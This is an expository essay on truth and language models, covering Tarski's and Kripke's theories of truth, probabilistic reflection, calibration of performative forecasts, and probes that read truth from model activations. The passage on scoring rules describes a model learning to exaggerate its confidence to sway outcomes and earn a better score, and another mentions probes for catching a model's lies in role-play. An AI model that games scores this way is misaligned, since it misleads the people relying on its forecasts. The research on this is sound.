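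3. *s* is true if and only if *s* is not true. (This follows from the first two lines, because *s* and "the sentence on page 347, line 31" are the same thing.)

If *s* is true, line 3 makes it not true, and if it is not true, line 3 makes it true.

Tarski found two premises essential to the argument. The first is that the language is *semantically closed*, meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and that we can assert all their T-sentences in it. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. The observation in line 2 is not essential, because we can derive a contradiction without observing anything. A sentence that begins with "Every sentence" is called applicable if it is true of itself. "Every sentence is short" is applicable, because that sentence is short. The contradiction comes from "Every sentence is non-applicable". If this sentence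 is true of itself, it is non-applicable, so it is not true of itself. If it is not true of itself, it is applicable, so it is true of itself.

Tarski kept the ordinary laws of logic and gave up semantic closure. Truth for one language then has to be defined in a second language, truth for the second in a third, and so on. Each metalanguage has to be "essentially richer" than the object language whose truth it defines, because otherwise we could translate it back into the object language and reconstruct the liar paradox there. Since English has no exactly specified structure, Tarski thought the question of whether it is consistent has no exact meaning. He would only guess that an exactly specified language closely resembling English would be inconsistent.

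Self-referential sentences can have ordinary truth values, and an evaluator can label those that do like any other sentence. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", which is then true. *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) tested language models on such sentences, for example "This sentence has five words". GPT-4 did better than chance but seemed to have difficulty with self-reference.

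Kripke shows that we cannot filter out paradoxical sentences by their wording. Suppose Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Normally we could check this by counting. But suppose that Nixon's other assertions are half true and half false, that his one remaining assertion is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false. Two language models that evaluate each other's outputs could produce the same pattern, even though neither output would look odd by itself.

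### The theorem for arithmetic

Tarski's undefinability theorem turns the paradox into a proof. It concerns the language of arithmetic, which has numerals, signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and logical words such as "not" and "for every number". This language has no names for sentences, but Kurt Gödel showed how to do without them. Give every formula a code number, and statements about formulas become statements about numbers. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of the sentence φ. The theorem then reads:

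No formula True(*x*) of arithmetic is such that, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, True(⌜φ⌝) holds if and only if φ holds.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to its own code number. The method for building one is called diagonalisation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* sets it out in full. In outline:

1. A formula such as "*x* is even" has a gap, *x*. Putting a number into the gap produces a sentence. This is a mechanical operation, so there is a matching calculation on code numbers. Let sub(*m*, *n*) be the code number of the sentence we get by putting *n* into the gap of formula number *m*. Arithmetic can express this calculation.
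2. Take any formula A(*x*), and let B(*x*) be the formula "A holds of sub(*x*, *x*)".
3. B(*x*) has a code number too. Call it *k*. Put *k* into the gap of B(*x*), and call the resulting sentence D.
4. D is B(*k*), so D holds if and only if A holds of sub(*k*, *k*). But sub(*k*, *k*) is the code number of formula number *k* with *k* in its gap, which is D itself. So D holds if and only if A(⌜D⌝) holds.
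5. Suppose that True(*x*) existed. Let A(*x*) be "not True(*x*)". By step 4, D holds if and only if True(⌜D⌝) does not. By the definition of True, D holds if and only if True(⌜D⌝) does. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formula.

Arithmetic cannot define its own truth, but it can express "*x* is the code number of a provable sentence", because checking a proof is mechanical. Truth and provability therefore differ. If everything provable is true, as it should be, some true sentences have no proof. Tarski derived Gödel's incompleteness theorem from his undefinability theorem in this way.

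According to *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), the theorem does not rule out defining truth for a restricted language, defining it in a stronger metalanguage, or using partial truth predicates that do not satisfy every T-sentence. In set theory, for example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Azriel Levy found a series of formulas, each of which defines truth for a limited class of sentences. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to a sentence in one of these classes, but no single formula defines truth for all of them.

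### What this means for a language model

Suppose an idealised model can read sentences of any length and always gives the same verdict on the same sentence. Because the model computes its verdicts, a formula of arithmetic can express "the model outputs 'true' for sentence number *x*". By the theorem, this formula does not define truth. Diagonalisation produces a sentence D that is true if and only if the model does not output "true" for D. The model therefore either accepts D when it is false or fails to accept D when it is true.

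A real model can process only finitely many sentences, because their length is limited, so a list could define truth for them, as in Tarski's fragment with 1,000 sentences. D would have to encode the model's billions of weights, so it would almost certainly be too long for the model to process. The theorem rules out only exact agreement on every sentence. It allows a model to be right 99.9% of the time, or even about every sentence it can process. It doesn't imply that a model will make any particular mistake, such as one about Riga.

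Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, draws a stronger conclusion with a theorem that every system in a growing series leaves some logical task unsolved. He treats the reasoning part of each system as a formal theory that is consistent, has axioms a computer could list, and contains enough arithmetic. A system solves a sentence if its theory proves or refutes it.

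The proof rests entirely on Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem, which says that any such theory leaves some sentence undecided. Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem (which limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs) add only commentary. The proof has a gap. Majumdar shows that a certain sentence is outside the set of sentences the theory settles. Because this set is part of the set of all tasks the system solves, he concludes that the sentence is outside the larger set too. That does not follow, just as Tallinn is outside Latvia, which is part of the European Union, yet Tallinn is in the European Union. To close the gap, he would have to assume that a system can solve a logical task only by proving or refuting the sentence in its theory, but a language model can correctly output "true" without a proof.

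The other assumptions fit language models poorly too. Some models reject both a statement and its negation, so their verdicts do not form a consistent theory. The theorem also does not identify a task that no system can solve, since a larger theory can settle what a smaller one left open. Majumdar's main result, that gains shrink towards zero as systems expand, holds because the share of tasks solved never falls, by assumption, and cannot exceed 100%. It does not depend on logic, and it would also hold for systems that eventually solved every task.

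*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) also applies Gödel's reasoning to language models, but concedes that a model has no explicit internal representation of its axioms or rules in the sense the theorem requires. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses diagonalisation differently. Given a list of all possible models, one can construct a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on one question, from the second model's on another, and so on, so every model makes at least one mistake. This argument doesn't require a theory inside the model, but it assumes separate levels because the correct answers must be defined outside the models.

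Most evaluations easily meet the assumption that the levels are separate. The sentences about cities do not contain the word "true", and the labels are outside the model. The assumption is harder to meet when models assess claims about truth, including each other's.

### Kripke's stages

Kripke wanted a language with a single word "true" that applies to the language's own sentences. He starts with the word applying to no sentences, then extends it to more of them in stages.

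At stage 0, "true" does not yet apply to any sentence, but we can evaluate every sentence that does not contain it. For example, "Riga is in Latvia" is true. At stage 1, we may call a sentence true if it was true at stage 0, and not true if it was false. This gives more sentences values, and we use those values at stage 2, and so on. As with the third value for vague sentences, "not A" has no value if A has none, but "A or B" is true if either half is true, even if the other half has no value. Under these rules, a sentence that has received a value never loses it.

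Here are three sentences at successive stages. The second is known as the truth-teller.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Riga is in Latvia" is true. | no value | true | true |
| This sentence is true. | no value | no value | no value |
| This sentence is not true. | no value | no value | no value |

The first sentence gets a value one stage after "Riga is in Latvia" does. The truth-teller and the liar never get values, because each could get one only after it already had one.

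The language has a fixed set of sentences, so the process eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing new, though this may take infinitely many stages. Kripke calls the result a fixed point. At a fixed point, A and "A is true" are both true, both false, or both without a value.

Whether we declare the truth-teller true or false at stage 0, the process reaches another fixed point. The liar has no value at any fixed point, because calling it true makes it false at the next stage. So only the liar is paradoxical, while the truth-teller is undetermined. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports that language models tend to treat undetermined circular sentences as contradictions.

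Kripke's method also handles cases that defeat Tarski's levels. Suppose that two model judges, A and B, have each output two statements:

- Judge A: "Riga is in Latvia" and "Everything B has output is false."
- Judge B: "Tallinn is in Latvia" and "Everything A has output is false."

In Tarski's hierarchy, each sweeping statement would have to be on a higher level than the other. In Kripke's construction, the statements about cities get their values at stage 0. At stage 1, B's sweeping statement is false, because A was right about Riga. At stage 2, both of B's statements have turned out false, so A's sweeping statement is true. (Kripke's own example has Nixon and his lawyer John Dean calling each other liars.)

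As with vague sentences, the drawback is that we cannot correctly say, within the language, that a sentence without a value is not true. Saying this of the liar sentence would repeat the liar sentence. We have to say it in a metalanguage, as we did in English in the last few paragraphs. An evaluator who adopted Kripke's construction would need "no value" as a third label, and would have to assign it in the metalanguage.

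### Probability in place of truth

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proposed keeping every sentence but replacing truth with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) presents the idea. In it, they object that Kripke's approach puts no limit on how many sentences end up undefined, and that many of these are sentences people care about.

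In their system, P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, and the language has a symbol for P itself. Ideally, the system would be certain of its own probabilities. Exact certainty brings the liar back, so they require slightly less. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(⌜φ⌝) < *b*) = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does.

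In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a sentence related to the liar paradox, labeled G: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

- If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it is below 0.3. But that is G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that it is above 0.3. Then G would be certainly false, and P(G) would be 0.
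- So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The principle applies only to ranges with 0.3 strictly inside them. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not which side of 0.3 it is on. It gives a probability of 0.3 to "slightly below", which is consistent with P(G) = 0.3.

With 50% in place of 30%, the same reasoning gives P(G) = 0.5. If the system were certain that P(G) was exactly 0.3, it would also be certain that G was false, and the contradiction would return.

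This result does not remove the need for a metalanguage. The principle describes the system from outside, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system cannot assign any positive probability to its own coherence together with an inner version of the principle. The proof that a suitable P exists also does not show how to compute one. *How to express self-referential probability* instead builds probabilities with a construction like Kripke's, which gives some sentences only a range of values. None of this describes an existing language model, since the probabilities that models report often break much simpler rules.

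### When a confidence report changes the outcome

A prompt can include a sentence similar to the liar sentence: "You will not output 'true' in reply to this sentence." The model's reply determines whether the sentence is true. If the model outputs "true", the sentence is false, and if it outputs "false", the sentence is true, so either verdict is wrong. This is not a paradox, because an evaluator can label the sentence correctly after seeing the reply.

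Confidence reports can do the same. Suppose a traffic app tells drivers that the main road out of Riga will be jammed at five o'clock, and reports its confidence, *r*. The higher *r* is, the more drivers stay away. Let *f*(*r*) be the chance that the forecast is right once the app has reported *r*. A calibrated report has to match the chance that results from it:

*r* = *f*(*r*).

If *f*(*r*) = 1 − *r*, the chance of a jam is 10% after a report of 90% and 80% after a report of 20%. The only calibrated report is 50%.

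Now suppose that all the drivers avoid the road if the app reports 50% or more and take it otherwise. Any report below 0.5 then makes a jam certain (*f*(*r*) = 1), and any other report prevents one (*f*(*r*) = 0), so no calibrated report exists. If *f* is continuous, a calibrated report always exists, because *f*(*r*) − *r* is at least 0 when *r* = 0 and at most 0 when *r* = 1, so it equals 0 for some *r* from 0 to 1.

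The app could still look calibrated by alternating between 49% and 51%. The road would then be jammed half the time, so an evaluator who grouped all reports near 50% would see nothing wrong, even though a jam followed every report of 49% and no report of 51%.

The truth-teller also has a counterpart. If people act so that *f*(*r*) = *r*, every report is calibrated, so the evaluator can learn nothing about the forecaster from calibration.

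Even where a calibrated report exists, the usual scores may not reward it. Suppose a model forecasts that a restaurant will be full tonight, and a confident forecast draws more guests, so that *f*(*r*) = 0.3 + 0.5*r*. The calibrated report is 0.6. Its expected Brier score (lower is better) is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

If the model reports 100% instead, the chance of a full restaurant rises to 80%, and the expected score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate, which would fill restaurants. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that standard scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for yes-or-no questions, if the report has bounded influence on the outcome,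 one can design a score whose best report is arbitrarily close to calibrated. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes.

An evaluator can usually avoid the problem by keeping the judged answer fixed. The model answers first, and the evaluator stores the answer and labels it without using the confidence report. Then *f*(*r*) is the same number whatever the model reports, and that number is the only calibrated report. The truth of "Riga is in Latvia" doesn't depend on the report, but some test designs let the report affect the grading. If the model may revise its answer after stating low confidence, the report can change which answer the evaluator marks, so the evaluator should score the stored answer. A judge model that sees "I'm only 30% sure" next to the answer may mark it more harshly, so the evaluator should hide the confidence from the judge.

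Forecasts that people act on are harder to score, because their actions can change the outcome. An evaluator can make the score meaningful again by keeping the forecast sealed until the outcome is known. But a sealed forecast of a traffic jam is tested only when drivers have had no warning, so its accuracy may not carry over to days when they see it.

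## Looking for truth in a model's internal activity

An evaluator can look for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without asking the model whether a statement is true. For example, they can run "The city of Riga is in Latvia." through the model and look for a pattern in the activations that indicates truth. To recognise this pattern, researchers usually train a probe on statements they have already labelled true or false, so any assumptions about truth they made when labelling carry over to the probe.

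### From labelled statements to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. We can treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. Building a probe then takes four steps:

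1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations for one token at one layer.
3. Find a direction in the space along which the true statements tend to lie further than the false ones.
4. Score a new statement by how far its point lies in that direction, and classify it as true if the score passes a threshold.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark chose which token to probe by experiment. They prompted LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" true or false, and replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements in three places moved the answer towards "true": the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark probed the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole sentence but has not yet started to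 answer. Most later probes also use the last token.

The simplest probe is the mean-difference probe. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ the average of the false ones. The direction and the score are

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation for the new statement minus the average over all statements, and θ · x is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in θ and x. Suppose each token's activation had only two numbers, with μ⁺ = (2, 1) and μ⁻ = (−2, −1). Then θ = (4, 2). A statement at x = (1, −1) gets θ · x = 4 − 2 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true. The function σ only maps a distance to the range from 0 to 1, so the 0.88 is not a probability that the statement is true.

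Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. With either method, a flat boundary separates the true points from the false ones, and the "truth direction" is perpendicular to it, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains for probes of this kind. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the activations of 11 models to between two and eight dimensions and classified each point by whether it lay closer to the average right answer or the average wrong one. This simple method matched the AUC of a trained probe to within 0.02. AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards.

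Probes like these assume that every training statement is either true or false, that the labels are correct, and that going from false to true shifts the activations in the same direction whatever the topic. The last assumption holds surprisingly well in some cases. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that saw only the words of each statement. After training on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", the word classifier was right about Spanish vocabulary 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were right 97% of the time.

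### Searching without labels

Statements can't be reliably labeled true or false if nobody knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

For each yes-or-no question, they write one statement that answers "yes", x⁺, and one that answers "no", x⁻, and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and likewise for "no", because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word itself. A probe p then assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts p to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

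loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is zero only if one of the numbers is 0. Burns and colleagues interpret it as the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Some examples:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
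|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the output cannot be the model's confidence. A model might be 60% confident, but training would still push the probe's outputs towards 1 and 0. The last two rows show that the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the better result, so the method could not score below 50%.

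The probe trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe trained without labels stayed about the same, at 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after. This suggested that activations could reveal something the output did not.

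Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The loss was almost zero, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It was separating statements by whether they contained the word "not", even though subtracting the averages should have removed that difference.

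Better preparation of the data might fix that case, but the loss has a more general weakness. Any rule that picks exactly one statement from every pair has a loss of zero, and for 100 pairs there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pick. A simple probe cannot carry out most of them, but it might still pick the statements that most people accept, which are the same as the true ones wherever popular opinion is clear and correct. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "yes" and "no" is gone. Similarly, in Tarski's definition, the clauses for "not" and "and" constrain which sets of sentences can be true together, but only the clauses about "Riga" and "is in Latvia" settle whether "Riga is in Latvia" is true.

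### The trouble with "not"

Probes trained with labels also have difficulty with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with affirmative statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested them on scientific facts. They next tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the affirmative scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data.

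| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with the extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Scores of around 40% are worse than guessing, so the probes must have been detecting something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested close association as one candidate. "Riga" and "Latvia" are closely associated, and both words appear in "Riga is in Latvia", which is true, and "Riga is not in Latvia", which is false. The probability that a model gives to a statement follows a similar pattern. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between this probability and truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

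Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. They approximate the activation *a* for a statement as

*a* = μ + τ t_G + τ *p* t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Leaving out μ, the four cases are:

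| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | t_G + t_P | −t_G − t_P |
| Negated | t_G − t_P | −t_G + t_P |

A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. When we apply it to negated statements, the average gap between the scores of true and false ones is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, cannot tell true ones from false ones if the two are equally long, and labels them backwards if t_P is longer.

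The solution is to train on both affirmative and negated statements, estimate both directions, and classify with t_G. In Llama 3 8B, this gave 93.9% accuracy on topics left out of the training data. Ordinary logistic regression on the same mixture scored 94.5%, so the negated examples explain the improvement on new topics, and the two-direction method adds nothing. The two-direction method did better than logistic regression on new types of statement. It scored 75.1% on sentences with "and" or "or", against 70.2%. It also correctly identified 95% of the model's clear lies and truthful replies in role-play, against 79%, although this test had only 104 replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand.

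The method also works on a larger and more recent model. *Social Priors* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish words. The AUC was 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. In 15 versions of the model, the same direction separated 200 held-out statements with a median AUC of 0.96.

Words other than "not" can also reverse a probe's results. *How High Is 0.6?* gives figures for probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. A classifier that uses only the words gets every case wrong, because a number that makes a "larger than" statement true makes the matching "smaller than" statement false. The probe was right 7% of the time on the 13-billion-weight model and 55% of the time on the 70-billion-weight model. The larger model's probe was not simply following the words, but its accuracy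 was still close to guessing.

### Layer, difficulty and instructions

Bürger and colleagues read Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 12, where those for true and false statements were furthest apart. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using nine tasks that require progressively more steps. The examples below follow the patterns of those tasks.

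| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| F0: one fact | Riga is in Latvia. |
| F1: one negated fact | Riga is not in Peru. |
| F2: two facts | Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is in Estonia. |
| F3: counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Latvia: Riga, Liepāja. |
| F4: counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Latvia: Riga, Oslo, Liepāja, Rome, Tallinn. |
| F5: two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Latvia and 1 in Estonia: Riga, Oslo, Liepāja, Rome, Tallinn, Paris. |
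| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for simple facts (F0) was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probe had an AUC of about 0 on negated facts (F1), meaning it almost always ranked false negations above true ones. From the middle layers on, it worked well on negations too. Testing an early layer only on affirmative statements would have made the probe look like an almost flawless truth detector.

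The two directions account for the change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and after that t_G explained more than t_P. These shares roughly correspond to the squared lengths in the formula above, which predicts that an F0 probe will get negations backwards at layer 7, fail to separate true negations from false ones around layer 12, and classify them correctly in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger's two directions capture a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth in language models.

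Task difficulty also affects how well probes work. Probes for tasks F0 to F3 worked from early or middle layers, but those for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks worked only in late layers. A model can solve F3, which looks like a counting task, by checking two facts, and the results for F3 resemble those for F2. A probe trained on F3 did little better than guessing on F4 (an AUC of 0.57), although one trained on F4 reached 0.82. So the activations carried information about whether the count was right, but in a different direction from the one for simple facts. Performance began to break down with lists of just three cities.

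The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Probes separated right from wrong answers well for statements with one operation, but badly for those with two or three. The wrong answers were within 10 of the right ones, and the model could not write out its working. It may not have computed the result by the time it reached the full stop, leaving nothing for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped show whether this happened. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone may have had some effect.

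Finally, they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the direction found with this instruction was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. The instruction also made some probes more general. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without the instruction but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it. An evaluator who trains a probe on bare statements and applies it to answers in a conversation may therefore be using the wrong direction. Such a probe can still work well, though. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on bare statements in Llama 3.3 70B still had an AUC of 0.92 on statements in chat format. But the paper warns that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes.

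### Statements the model knows nothing about

All of these probes sort statements into two groups. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this is a mistake, and that it is one of three flawed assumptions behind most earlier work:

- *Truth and falsehood lie on one axis.* If they did, the model's support for a statement would always equal 1 minus its support for the negation. But a model may have learned nothing that supports either.
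- *The labels match what the model has learned.* We can look at a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false. A model that never came across Bissau in training has no such information, and a probe trained on our label may reflect our knowledge instead of the model's.
- *The signal is at the last token.* "The city of Riga is located in Latvia." becomes true or false at the word "Latvia". The model may not carry the result forward to the full stop.

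To test probes without the first assumption, they needed statements that a model could not have learned anything about. They generated names that don't occur in the real world or in fiction, and built three datasets with a third class, "neither". About half of the statements in each dataset contain "not".

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
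| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

"Neither" here means that the model hasn't learned whether a statement is true or false, unlike the third truth value that some logicians give to vague sentences. A true statement about a town so small that the model learned nothing about it would count as "true" in the dataset and "neither" for the model.

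Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token in a statement. It uses multiple-instance learning, a method for cases where we have a label for a group but don't know which member of the group is responsible for it. The group is the set of tokens in one statement. To build the part of the probe that detects truth, they proceed in three stages:

1. They train a classifier on whole statements, which picks out the tokens that best distinguish true statements from the rest.
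2. They relabel the tokens. A token counts as positive only if it scores highly and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" after "The city of Riga is located in".
3. They train a second classifier on the relabelled tokens, and its direction is the "is-true" direction.

They do the same for "is-false" and "is-neither" and combine the three scores into probabilities. A statistical method called conformal prediction then converts these into a set of possible labels, which is guaranteed to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The verdict is confident if the set has only one label and uncertain if it has several. The guarantee doesn't remove the second assumption, because "correct" here means matching the label people gave in the dataset, not what the model has learned.

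Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods on 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Two-way probes, including the mean-difference probe and Bürger's, often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false, and they transferred poorly from one dataset to another. When asked directly, models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, answered "false" too often. sAwMIL performed best overall and transferred best.

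The two-way probes were at a disadvantage because their training data had no "neither" statements, so they could only leave a case open when their scores were inconclusive. An ordinary three-way classifier trained on all three classes is a fairer comparison. It came close to sAwMIL when given only the last token, but did worse when given the whole statement and when applied to a new dataset. Much of the gain therefore comes from adding the third class, and the rest from choosing the right tokens. However, the "is-neither" direction may partly detect strange words, since every "neither" statement contains invented names.

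### Steering, and whether true and false are opposites

A direction can separate true from false statements without having any effect on what the model outputs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested for an effect by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They stopped just before the end of a statement, at "The city of Riga is located in", and added or subtracted a multiple of the direction. They then recorded the change in the log-probability of the right ending and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

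(change for the right ending when adding − change when subtracting) − (the same difference for the random ending).

Suppose that adding the direction raises the figure for "Latvia" by 0.5 and subtracting it lowers the figure by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the difference for "Peru" is 0.3, the effect is 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5. Without subtracting the difference for "Peru", a direction that made all country names more likely would look like a truth direction. The researchers divided each effect by the spread of the unexplained variation and ignored its sign, so the results show how large each effect was but not whether it was positive or negative.

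Across the 48 combinations of model and dataset, sAwMIL's "is-true" direction had a pooled effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the mean-difference direction. Bürger's probe had nearly as large an effect as sAwMIL, at 0.411, although it was much worse at classifying statements. A direction can evidently influence outputs without reliably indicating which statements are true.

The low figure for mean difference is surprising, because in 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that it steered models better than the other methods they compared. A mean-difference direction from cities and negated cities moved LLaMA-2-13B's verdicts on false Spanish translations 85% of the way to its verdicts on true ones, compared with 33% for logistic regression. But they steered at the end of a finished statement and measured the model's verdict, whereas the 2026 experiment steered before the last words and measured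 what the model would assert. In the 2023 work, even a mean-difference direction that separated likely from unlikely text, with no true or false statements in its training data, moved the verdicts 70% of the way. True statements in this vocabulary test are usually likely ones, so an effect on verdicts does not show that the direction represents truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the "is-true" and "is-false" directions using a measure called effective rank. It would be 1 if the directions were exact opposites, with truth and falsehood at two ends of one line, and 2 if they were perpendicular and of equal length. They measured an effective rank of 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the ordinary three-way classifier, and concluded that language models represent true and false as related but distinct, not simple opposites.

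This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because each direction separates one class from *both* of the others. If true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" ones (0, 3), the true and false averages differ only in the first coordinate. But the mean-difference direction for "is-true" is (1, 0) minus the average of the other two classes, (−0.5, 1.5), which gives (1.5, −1.5). The direction for "is-false" is (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are perpendicular, so their effective rank is 2. If the "neither" class were halfway between true and false, at (0, 0), the two directions would be exact opposites. The measured value is therefore evidence against the idea that unknown statements sit in the middle of a line from false to true, but it does not show that true and false statements differ along more than one axis.

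### Fiction and unfamiliar names

The statement "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, classify it as "neither" true nor false, along with statements that use invented names such as Staakess. They expected models to treat statements about fiction differently from those with invented names, since a model has probably read about Bikini Bottom but not about Staakess.

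The experiments covered 21 open-weight models. Each started with true statements that a model or probe had accepted, then treated some "neither" statements as true and counted how many of the true statements the model or probe no longer accepted. The prompting version put 100 "neither" statements before a question about one of the true statements. The probing version moved the "neither" statements into the "true" class and retrained the probe.

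| Median share of truths no longer accepted (prompting) | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| After invented statements, two versions | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |
| After fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| After fictional statements that are true in their story | 17% | 29% |

With probes, the shares stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for words. The two sets of results measure different things, though Dies and colleagues read both as signs of how stable a model's beliefs are. Retraining a probe changes nothing in the model, so the small figures show that true statements lie well away from "neither" ones in the activations. The large figures come from models that had just been given 100 lines of apparent nonsense, which could reasonably count as evidence that the next statement is nonsense too.

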